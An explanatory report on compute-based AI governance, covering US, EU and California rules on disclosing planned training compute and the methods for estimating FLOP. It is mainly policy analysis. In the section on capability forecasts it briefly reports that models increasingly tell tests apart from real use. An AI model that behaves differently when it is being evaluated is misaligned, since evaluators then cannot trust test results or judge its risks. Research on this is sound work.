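# Disclosing planned training compute: what can be checked, and what it says about future AI capabilities

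## What is a compute plan, and why would a government ask for one?

A compute plan is an AI developer's statement, made before or during a model's training, of how much computing power ("compute") it intends to use, on what hardware and when. In a capability forecast, the developer instead predicts what a future model will be able to do, by what date or at what score on a test. A government that wants warning of what developers are about to build could ask for either. The case for asking for a compute plan depends on whether outsiders can check it and learn something from it about the future model.

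Governments have seldom had advance notice of large training runs. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) wrote that only AI companies knew the specifics of their largest training runs until the United States issued a reporting rule in October 2023 (since revoked). The US government typically learned of an advanced model when its developer announced it.

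### How developers train a model

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that developers adjust during training until the model does its task well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes the usual stages. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound through the model to give it broad general abilities. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower data or use reinforcement learning, rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones. Running the finished model is called inference, and every answer requires further computation. Recent "reasoning" models generate long intermediate steps before they answer, so they need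 more compute for both inference and training.

The unit of this work is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP measures a total, and FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, which has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second and performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. Multiplying that by the number of chips and the number of weeks gives roughly a model's training compute. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2×10^21 FLOP and its successor GPT-4 at 2×10^25, ten thousand times as much.

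### Why a large run needs arranging in advance

A training run of 3×10^26 FLOP would use fifteen times as much compute as Belfield's figure for GPT-4. On 100,000 A100 chips working at peak speed, it would take about 16 weeks. Real runs fall short of peak speed, but newer chips are faster, so the run could take more or less time than that. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that 10^26 FLOP would cost about $70 million, using what they called a rather optimistic rental rate. At that rate, this run would cost about $210 million, excluding staff and experiments.

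Sastry and colleagues calculate that a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts of electricity, not counting networking, storage and cooling. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would draw more than 125 megawatts. A site on that scale can cost several billion dollars and needs permits and an allocation of power from the grid. The chips may also be slow to arrive. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large orders.

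A developer has to arrange all of this more than a month before training starts, so some seller, landlord, utility or lender learns something about the run in advance. These preparations have also become harder to overlook, because developers are buying more chips. Training compute for notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, according to Sastry and colleagues, while the amount of computation a dollar buys doubled only about every two years. Developers bought more chips to make up the difference.

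### Two statements about the same model

Suppose a developer tells a regulator, "We will train with about 3×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips next spring." This could prove false in several ways, which would be discovered at different times. If the chips never ship, the seller and the data centre's owner know before spring. If the site lacks an adequate power connection, the utility knows. If the run uses only a third of the stated compute, the evidence accumulates in usage records during the run.

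Much of that last kind of evidence already exists. Compute providers, the firms that give AI developers access to chips in data centres, collect billing information and basic technical data on how customers use their hardware. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) judges that this is probably enough to develop ways of telling a large training run from inference and of estimating how much compute the run used. Providers would need access to the customer's code and data to show what data the developer trained on or whether it ran a particular safety test.

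These checks have two weaknesses. Most of what an outsider can learn before spring concerns capacity, which can be used for things other than training. Sastry and colleagues cite a Google estimate that inference took 60 per cent of the energy it spent on machine learning in 2019, 2020 and 2021, so a developer with 100,000 chips in a building could be planning a much smaller training run than the one it announced. The record-keeper may also have a stake in the matter, because some leading developers run their own data centres or have exclusive partnerships with the firms that do.

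Suppose the developer instead says, "our next model will do a week of research work unaided." Before training, the only evidence is the performance of smaller or earlier models and the developer's extrapolation from them, and the developer holds most of that evidence. Once the model exists, someone has to build week-long research tasks, define what counts as help, and decide how often the model must succeed. A clear success would be hard to dispute, but a failure would be less conclusive, because a tester with more effective methods might have got better results from the same model. Heim and Koessler recommend that evaluators apply fine-tuning and other enhancements for this reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that results on pre-release tests do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test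 from real use.

So the capability statement is harder to test, and it can only be tested later. Its large advantage is that it addresses what governments worry about, which is the harm a model could do. A regulator who confirms a figure of exactly 3×10^26 FLOP still has to work out what the resulting model might do.

### Why researchers consider compute governable

The idea of governing AI through compute predates the current laws. Sastry and colleagues credit Tim Hwang, writing in 2018, as one of the first to raise it, and their paper is the fullest early statement of it. They compare compute with the other inputs to AI (data, algorithms and skilled people) and find that it differs in four ways.

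Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. It is excludable because whoever holds the chips can refuse to let others use them, whereas a published algorithm cannot be withdrawn. It is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up their speed, while there is no comparable measure of a research team's talent. Its supply is also concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips when the paper appeared.

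Detectability and quantifiability make a compute plan checkable, and concentration means a regulator has to ask fewer firms. Excludability matters mainly for enforcement, because it allows a government to have chips withheld from a developer that breaks the rules. *Verification of Frontier AI*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, outlines a scheme that combines checking with enforcement. Developers would notify a government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and compute providers would verify the notice before granting access to the chips.

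Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that a data centre can sit underground or inside another industrial facility, and that finding one does not reveal which models it hosts. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the paper, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge that several of its 19 authors worked at OpenAI and say that suspicion of bias on that account is healthy. The authors' employer might affect the choice of what to regulate, but not the physical facts about chips and power.

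### Why a regulator wants notice before training

Belfield argues that waiting to test each model when it appears may be too late, because developers often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it, and by then a thief may have copied it. Some risks also arise inside the company, before any customer uses the model. Sastry and colleagues note that a model in internal use may have easier access to private code and data, including its own weights, than one the public reaches through a website.

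Security is the most time-sensitive reason to ask for a plan. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer who estimates its training compute beforehand can have strong protection in place during the run, when the weights first become worth stealing. Belfield reported in September 2024 that no company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, the level that would probably stop criminal syndicates and insiders. A regulator that hears of a run months ahead can ask about such protection while there is still time to build it.

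Testing also takes time to prepare. A government institute that plans to test whether a model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons must find specialists, prepare tasks and arrange access. If it knows that a run ends in July, it can hire in the spring. Belfield proposes that developers also submit, before a frontier run, a structured case that the run is acceptably safe, including the capabilities they expect and their plans for evaluation. He thinks the burden would be modest because only a few companies can carry out such runs, and they do so only once or twice a year. Energy planners have a separate interest in compute plans because large runs need so much power. Belfield estimates that a run of 2×10^29 FLOP, which he considers possible by 2030, would need 5 gigawatts, about the demand of a city of a million people.

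Advance notice also puts developers' confidential plans at risk. Sastry and colleagues think a file of every leading developer's plans would be an unusually attractive target for commercial and foreign spies. Even staff who leave the regulator for a competing developer could take valuable knowledge with them.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) sets out three ways for the notice to reach the government: voluntary disclosure, mandatory reporting, and audits by the regulator or a third party. Disclosure and reporting both start with the developer's own account, which Heim, Fist and colleagues warn may not always be reliable, given growing incentives to obscure the results. A statement that others can check is useful for this reason.

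### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for the compute plan runs as follows.

1. The amount of compute that goes into training drives what a model can do. (A premise about prediction.)
2. Large amounts of compute leave traces with parties other than the developer. (A premise about checking.)
3. A capability forecast leaves no such traces until the model exists. (A premise about checking.)
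4. Therefore the compute plan should be the core of any forward-looking disclosure. (The conclusion.)

The premise about prediction rests on scaling laws, which are measured regularities between training compute and a model's "loss", its error on the training task. Loss falls fairly smoothly as compute increases. According to Heim and Koessler, loss correlates with capability and capability with risk, but every link is imperfect, so training compute is only a very crude proxy for risk. The relationship between training compute and capability can also weaken over time. Better algorithms reach the same capability with less compute, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes an increasing share of the gains since January 2025 to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. Specialised models can also be very capable in their field with relatively little training compute.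 Heim, Anderljung and colleagues put the training compute of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than any human, at less than 10^23 FLOP, about a hundredth of what models like GPT-4 required. A regulator could therefore verify a compute plan perfectly and still misjudge the model.

The claim that large training runs leave detectable traces can fail even if scaling laws hold. If developers could spread a large run over many small sites, or split it among several cloud providers so that each part stayed below a reporting threshold, compute would still predict capability, but outsiders would not see the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) treats this as the strongest sceptical position, which holds that frontier training could become harder to detect within a decade. The evidence for this is modest so far. Start-ups have pre-trained models of up to 10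 billion parameters across continents, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion in 2020.

The third premise is nearly true of capability forecasts, but slightly too strong. A forecast usually rests on experiments with smaller models, which an auditor allowed inside the company could examine. However, no one outside the company holds evidence for the forecast.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also requires judging that a rough indicator outsiders can verify is worth more to a government than a direct statement they cannot. Heim and Koessler make a weaker claim. They want compute to serve as an initial filter that triggers light duties such as notification and closer study, with safety measures chosen mainly by testing what the model can do. Making compute the core of a disclosure relies much more on the premise about prediction, because compute then has to indicate what models will be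 able to do, whereas a filter only has to pick out the few that deserve a closer look.

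## Which laws have asked developers for their compute plans?

Two governments have sought notice of large training runs before the runs finish. The United States began in 2023, under an executive order that has since been revoked. The European Union requires such notice today, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers that fail to give it. Under California's law, whether a developer is covered depends on how much compute it intends to use, but the law doesn't collect that figure, so regulators have no plan to check.

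### The executive order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110*. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to start requiring two kinds of report.

Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", or showing an intent to develop them, had to report any "ongoing or planned activities" related to training, along with the security measures protecting the training process. They also had to report who held the model's weights and how the model performed in red-teaming, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

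The order defined a dual-use foundation model largely by what it could do. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters and perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. Nobody can apply that test to a model that does not exist yet, so the order told Commerce to set technical conditions and supplied interim ones. These covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order therefore used compute as a proxy for capability from the start. Even the lower threshold would have missed some important models, such as AlphaFold 2, which used less than 10^23 FLOP.

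The interim condition for reporting a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in a single data centre, with links between machines of more than 100 gigabits per second. At that speed, a cluster would complete 10^26 operations, the threshold for a reportable training run, in about eleven and a half days. At a third of that speed, it would need about five weeks. The government would therefore have learned from cluster reports which sites could carry out a reportable run in roughly a month, regardless of their stated purpose.

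The order's phrase "planned activities" could cover a training run's size, date, hardware and location, but the order didn't specify any of these, so the Commerce Department had to decide what to ask developers.

### The survey of January 2024

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president collect information on whether American industry can supply the country's defence. The president can require reports, inspect books and premises, and take sworn testimony. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that administers export controls, used this authority to send a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. According to the bureau's later notice in the Federal Register (2024), the survey went to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini, in *Commerce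 Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*, reported that major AI developers and compute providers had answered.

The Defense Production Act also keeps the answers confidential, unless the president finds that withholding them would harm the national defence. This protects developers from the spying risk that Sastry and colleagues describe, but outsiders cannot tell how specific the reported plans were or whether the training runs that followed resembled them. The survey shows that the US government could compel developers to answer questions about planned training, but it provides no public evidence on whether the answers were accurate.

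The choice of statute also affected the official reasons for asking. BIS argued that the armed forces would need to build these models into military equipment, intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, so the government had to know how many American companies were developing such models, planned to, or had the hardware to do so. BIS also cited safety, arguing that the government could not rely on models that behaved unpredictably or that attackers could disable or manipulate, and that adversaries might use these models to develop weapons.

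### The reporting rule proposed in September 2024

A single survey goes out of date as soon as a developer changes its plans. On 11 September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reporting regular. It covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, including companies' foreign branches, and anyone located in the United States. They would have had to notify BIS if they were doing either of the following, or planned to within six months:

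- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations;
- acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations per second for AI training, "without sparsity", and with links of more than 300 gigabits per second.

The words "without sparsity" greatly affect how many chips it takes to meet the cluster trigger. Some AI chips can skip part of the arithmetic when many of the numbers are zero, and manufacturers often advertise a peak speed about twice as high for that case. BIS excluded the higher figure in both its explanation and the text of the rule. A cluster of Nvidia A100s would need about 320,000 chips to cross the threshold at their ordinary peak speed, compared with about 160,000 at the doubled speed.

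BIS also dropped the interim definition's condition that all of a cluster's machines be in a single data centre, which would have brought in clusters spread over several linked buildings. But it tripled the required link speed, which would have excluded clusters with slower connections.

The notification dates were 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each notification had to list everything planned for the following six months. The developer from the previous section intends to train with 3×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips next spring. If it has decided by the autumn to start the run on 1 March, it would have to include the run in the notification of 15 October, four and a half months ahead. Because the dates were three months apart and each notification covered six months, if a run was planned well in advance, the bureau would learn of it between three and six months before it began.

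The rule did not require companies to report new plans between the quarterly dates, so a run planned late could begin before the company had to report it. If the company had decided on the same run on 16 January, its next notification would have been due on 15 April, more than six weeks after training started.

The notification would only be an email identifying the planned activity. BIS would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. If BIS found an answer incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit it. It would have seven days to respond to requests for clarification, and could ask for more time. A company with nothing new to report would still have to confirm this each quarter until it had done so seven times in a row. These confirmations would have helped with checking, because an explicit statement that no large run is planned can turn out to be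 false, whereas a missing report may only mean that the company thought the rule did not apply.

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well-resourced technology firms. It expected the survey to take 5,000 hours a year across all respondents, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. The burden was small because the rule targeted the next generation of models. BIS noted that the training threshold was higher than the compute used to train all or virtually all models then in use.

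#### What the bureau would have learned

The questions had to cover the topics in the executive order: ongoing or planned training and its security, possession of the weights, red-teaming results, and other matters of safety or national security. The list did not include the planned number of operations. A notification would have shown that a company expected to exceed 10^26 operations within six months, but not whether it planned 1.1×10^26 or ten times as many. BIS would have had to ask, which it was free to do because the list set a minimum.

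The cluster trigger could have given BIS a partial check on developers' answers. If a developer reported a run on rented chips, BIS could have looked for a matching report from the cluster's owner. This would have worked only for very large sites. If the 100,000 chips in the example were A100s, their combined peak would be about 3.1×10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the cluster trigger, so the owner would not have had to report them even though the developer would have had to report the run. BIS would then have had to use its powers under the Defense Production Act to inspect records and premises. The proposed rule set out a procedure for handling incomplete answers but none for testing whether a complete answer was true.

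The public had until 11 October 2024 to comment. BIS asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, the thresholds, and how to collect and store information that it called extremely sensitive. The rule was still a proposal that November, when AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, collected the text for its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump rescinded the order behind the rule on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The rescission removed the instruction to collect compute plans but did not repeal the Defense Production Act, on which both the survey and the proposed rule relied.

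### The turn to capability tests in 2026

The federal government returned to the subject in June 2026 with the White House's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which defines the models it covers by capability and mentions no amount of training compute. The order directs agencies to develop a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber operations. The agencies are to determine the level of ability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", and the Director of the National Security Agency makes the designation.

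Participation is voluntary. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development meets the designation. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order states that this part does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The developer planning to start on 1 March might train for 16 weeks. Under the 2024 proposal, the government would have heard of the run the previous October. Under the 2026 order, it may hear nothing until the summer, because officials can measure the model's cyber abilities only when there is something to test. It may hear nothing at all if the company doesn't take part. Test results would be much closer to what the government wants to know than advance notice of the run. The Congressional Research Service warns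 of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, agencies define covered models narrowly, or the review period proves too short.

Little is public about how the process works. In September 2026 CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration had finalised the framework by the beginning of August without publishing it. Neither the government nor the companies have to disclose the results of a review, or even that one took place, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model. The agencies might use compute informally to decide which models deserve attention, but the order does not direct them to.

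De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, argues that such a screen should exist and be public. Export-control rules have long relied on published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys or the speed of processors, while the government kept its assessment methods secret. She suggests that officials could likewise classify their cyber tests but publish a compute or capability threshold, so that developers know whether to expect a review. If officials chose compute, it would serve as the initial filter that Heim and Koessler recommend. To get advance notice, the government would also have to require developers to report before they crossed the threshold.

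### The European notification duty

The European Union's AI Act imposes such a duty. It places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to establish in advance, the act presumes that a model belongs in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold. GPT-4, at Belfield's figure, would exceed the European threshold but fall well below the American one.

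Article 52 of the act requires the developer to notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". The duty can therefore arise before the model meets the threshold. According to recital 112, one of the explanatory passages that precede the act's articles, training takes considerable planning and developers allocate computing resources in advance, so they can know before training ends whether their model will meet the threshold. Researchers make much the same argument for compute plans in general.

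The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) turn this into a procedure. Before starting the large pre-training run, a developer should estimate all the training compute it will use for the model. The Commission chose that moment because the planning and the allocation of chips have taken place by then. What follows depends on the estimate:

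1. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer should notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. If it does not, the developer should keep monitoring its actual and expected use of compute, during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify the Commission if the total has crossed the threshold or is going to.

Suppose a developer expects to use 8×10^24 FLOP and sends no notice. Some months later it decides on a round of reinforcement learning that will add 3×10^24. The expected total is now 1.1×10^25, and the two weeks begin when the developer knows this, even if the extra training has yet to start. The Commission treats later development by the same company as part of the same model's life, so the developer cannot restart the count by giving the improved version a new name. (Which activities belong in the total is a matter for the Commission's counting rules.)

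The European notice must give the estimated amount of compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3×10^25 FLOP, and describe how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations. The Commission does not list the type of chip, the location or the dates of the run among the required contents. A developer that bases its estimate on hardware would presumably have to describe that hardware, but one that calculates from the model's size and training data might not. The American proposal would not have guaranteed a full compute plan either, since its notification placed a run within a six-month period without giving its size.

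The European schedule also differs in setting no fixed warning period. A company that commits in September to a March training run well above the threshold already knows that the model will cross it. On a plain reading of Article 52, its notice is due within two weeks, about five months before training begins. The guidelines are less demanding in practice, because they call only for an estimate before the run starts. A company that completes its estimate the day before could send its notice after training has begun and still meet the two-week limit. The Commission's warning time therefore depends on when a developer can be said to "know" that its model will cross the threshold, and the developer holds most of the evidence about that.

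The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. A company could argue that Article 52 requires it to notify the Commission, but not to estimate its training compute on the Commission's timetable. That would be risky, because the Commission has said it will base enforcement on its own interpretation.

The duty to notify also does not cover every large training run. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers, wherever they are based, must notify the Commission about models they are going to place on the EU market. The act excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Internal use can still trigger the duty if a model supports a process essential to a product or service for others. A company that trains a model only for experiments therefore has a good argument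 that it does not have to notify the Commission, however much compute it uses. This leaves a gap in the coverage of risks that arise inside the company.

#### Enforcement since August 2026

The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it until 2 August 2026. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, says its AI Office can now request information, request access to a model for evaluation, require measures to reduce risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and issue fines of up to 3 per cent of global annual turnover. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives the alternative ceiling as €15 million. If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can also classify the model as having systemic risk on its own initiative.

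The AI Office still prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which its staff discuss a developer's practices with the company, and to use its formal powers where talks are not enough. It made its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. Mondaq does not list compute estimates among the subjects, so these requests don't show how closely the office examines the compute figures it receives.

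Developers must keep technical documentation of the computing resources and energy used in training, and must hand it over on request. The office could therefore compare the estimate made before a run with the total recorded afterwards. Both figures come from the same company, so the comparison would be more likely to reveal carelessness or a change of plan than a consistent falsehood. To detect a consistent falsehood, the office would need records from the suppliers of the chips, power or cloud service.

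#### The review of the threshold

The Commission must update the 10^25 threshold when technology makes it out of date. It can do this through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, without changing the rest of the AI Act. Pressure to use this power has been building for more than a year. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

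By February 2026 the Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that the Commission had still not committed to changing the threshold, although tens of models were likely to pass it in the following months. The presumption still applies at 10^25 FLOP.

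The 10^25 FLOP threshold no longer singles out frontier developers. At the rental rate Heim and Koessler used in 2024, that much compute cost about $7 million, which many companies nowhere near the frontier can afford. A low threshold brings in compute plans from more developers and limits how large a run can be without being reported. But the AI Office then has to pick out the few notices that concern the most advanced models, and each notice brings obligations for developers whose models may not warrant them. Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would match the American one, but it would end advance notice of runs between the two figures.

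### State laws and the words "intends to use"

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers "frontier developers", which it defines as developers that have trained or begun to train a frontier model and have used "or intend to use" more than 10^26 operations for it. Because intended compute counts, the law covers a company from the first day of a run meant to reach 3×10^26 FLOP, even before the run has used 10^26.

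SB 53 does not require developers to report their planned training compute. Its heavier duties fall on frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. A developer has to work out its planned compute to know whether it is covered, but it can keep the figure private. The definition also requires that training has at least begun, so a plan alone does not bring a developer under the law. The state could examine a compute plan only later, if there were a dispute over whether the company was covered, and internal budgets or chip contracts would then be natural evidence.

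When New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, the act covered developers that had already trained a frontier model and had spent more than $100 million on compute. Amendments agreed when the governor signed it that December brought it closer to California's law, so intended compute probably now helps determine which developers it covers. That would not by itself require developers to report their compute plans, and the same would be true of Illinois's SB 315 if its definition mentioned intended compute.

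### The main regimes compared

| Measure | Trigger | How far ahead | What is reported | To whom | Who checks it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 and survey | Run above 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological sequence data); cluster of 10^20 operations a second | No fixed period | Planned training, security, weights, red-teaming results; location and power of clusters | Commerce Department | Commerce, with powers of inspection under the Defense Production Act | Survey sent January 2024; order rescinded January 2025 |
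| US proposed rule of September 2024 | Run above 10^26 operations; cluster above 10^20 operations a second with links over 300 Gbit/s | Six months, updated quarterly | Existence of the planned run or cluster, then answers to questions | BIS | BIS, through follow-up questions and the same powers | Not finalised; the order behind it is rescinded |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | More than 10^25 FLOP, used or expected | Within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold | Estimated FLOP and method of estimation | European Commission | AI Office | In force; fines possible since August 2026; threshold under review |
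| US Executive Order 14409 | Classified test of cyber capability | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | No compute plan; voluntary access to the model | Federal government | Federal agencies; the NSA's director designates models | In force; framework unpublished |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations, used or intended, once training has begun | No advance notice | No compute plan; intended compute only decides who is covered | Nobody | No routine check of the planned amount | In force since January 2026 |

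## How is a planned amount of compute calculated, and what counts?

A developer can calculate its planned training compute from the hardware it will use or from the model it will train. The annex to the European Commission's 2025 guidelines sets out both methods, and developers may choose either or use one of their own. They also have to decide which of their computations count toward the model's total, and the rules in Europe and California differ on that.

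### Starting from the chips

The hardware-based method multiplies four quantities:

C = N × L × H × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips achieve in practice. If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer calculates the compute for each period separately and adds the results.

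The developer in the earlier sections planned to use about 3×10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips. Suppose that these are Nvidia H100s, that the run lasts 90 days, and that utilisation is 40 per cent. The Commission takes the H100's peak speed to be 989 trillion operations per second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the calculation is:

100,000 × 7,776,000 × (989×10^12) × 0.40 ≈ 3.1×10^26 FLOP

Utilisation is the least certain of the four inputs. Chips spend time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, and some work does not divide evenly among them. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the methods behind a public database of AI models, gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs on many chips. In the example, that range gives totals from 2.3×10^26 to 3.8×10^26 FLOP. Individual cases vary more widely, and Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning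 models* lists about 25 per cent for GPT-3 and 56.5 per cent for Google's LaMDA. A regulator who has confirmed the chips and dates would therefore also want to see the developer's utilisation on previous runs.

The peak speed and the utilisation must also refer to the same kind of arithmetic. Chips work faster when they store each number in fewer bits. The H100's peak of 989 trillion operations per second is for 16-bit numbers, and its 8-bit peak is about twice as high. If the developer used the 8-bit peak but kept a utilisation of 40 per cent measured against the 16-bit peak, its calculated total would double to 6.2×10^26 FLOP, even though the number of operations hadn't changed. The Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision.

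### Starting from the model

The architecture-based method counts the operations that training requires. For some large language models, the Commission accepts this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens, the words or word fragments the model trains on. A token counts each time the model trains on it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion.

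The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which the annex cites. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, called the forward pass. It multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. The training software then works back through the model to calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This backward pass takes about four operations per parameter, bringing the total to about six. Epoch AI explains that each layer needs two calculations in the backward pass, each about as large as the layer's forward pass. One is for how the error depends on the layer's parameters, and the other is for how it depends on the layer's inputs.

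The approximation leaves out part of the computation for attention, in which the model compares a token with others in the text, and that part grows with the length of the text. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives fuller counts. For Meta's Llama model with 405 billion parameters, it reports 2,448 billion operations per token, while multiplying the parameters by six gives 2,430 billion. For a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, it reports 394 billion, while the approximation gives 432 billion. The error for Qwen is about a tenth, much smaller than the uncertainty about utilisation.

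The Commission offers the formula only for "dense" models, which use every parameter to process every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many smaller networks, or experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, for example, has 671 billion parameters but activates only 37 billion for each token. The inactive parameters aren't used in any operations on that token, so P should be 37 billion. Epoch AI counts only active experts for this reason. The annex defines P as the total number of parameters, which is correct for dense models but would overstate DeepSeek-V3's training compute by a factor of about 18.

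With 3.1×10^26 FLOP, the developer in the example could train a model with 1 trillion active parameters on about 51 trillion tokens. A regulator that knew both the hardware and the model could compare the compute that each implies. If the developer reported the same chips and dates but only 15 trillion tokens, the formula would give 9×10^25 FLOP, and the implied utilisation would be less than 12 per cent. The regulator would then have good reason to ask whether the developer had understated the model's size or its training data, or also planned to use the chips for something else.

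### Checking DeepSeek-V3's figures

DeepSeek published enough about its model to make this comparison for a real run. It reports pre-training the model on 14.8 trillion tokens using H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market (DeepSeek, 2024). Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, extending the length of text the model could handle took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000, for a total of 2.788 million.

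The check has three steps:

1. From the model: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP.
2. From the chips: 2.664 million hours at a peak of 989 trillion operations per second ≈ 9.5×10^24 FLOP.
3. Dividing the first result by the second gives a utilisation of about 35 per cent.

Using all 2.788 million hours gives 33 per cent, but the 14.8 trillion tokens were for pre-training only, so the first figure is the better comparison. Both figures are about a third of the chips' 16-bit peak, which is within Epoch AI's usual range. If the formula used all 671 billion parameters, the chips would have had to run at more than six times that peak. DeepSeek did some of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, but even if that doubled the peak, the required speed would still be more than three times too high.

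Zhao and colleagues, who work at DeepSeek, later published figures that allow a closer check. They count 250 billion operations per token, rather than the approximation's 222 billion. This gives 3.7×10^24 FLOP for the pre-training run and a utilisation of 39 per cent, which matches the 38.94 per cent they measured. They also report that 2,048 chips processed 272.8 billion tokens a day. At that speed, 14.8 trillion tokens would take 54 days, or 2.67 million chip-hours, almost exactly the number in DeepSeek's original report.

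They also give a second utilisation figure, 43.73 per cent, for the same training. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so about half of the possible comparisons between tokens are unnecessary. The lower figure leaves these out, while the higher one follows a convention that includes them, which puts the run at about 4.2×10^24 FLOP. The same 54 days of training can therefore come to 3.3, 3.7 or 4.2×10^24 FLOP, depending on how someone counts the operations.

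All of these figures come from DeepSeek, so their agreement is better evidence against a careless error than against a deliberate one.

DeepSeek's figures also show how much a stated total can omit. The company put the cost of training at $5.576 million by multiplying the 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. It disclosed that this excluded earlier research and experiments with the model's design, algorithms and data. The total also leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from whose outputs DeepSeek-V3 learned during post-training, a technique called distillation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) criticises the figure for leaving out R1 and argues that the real cost of making the model was much higher.

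### What the European Union counts

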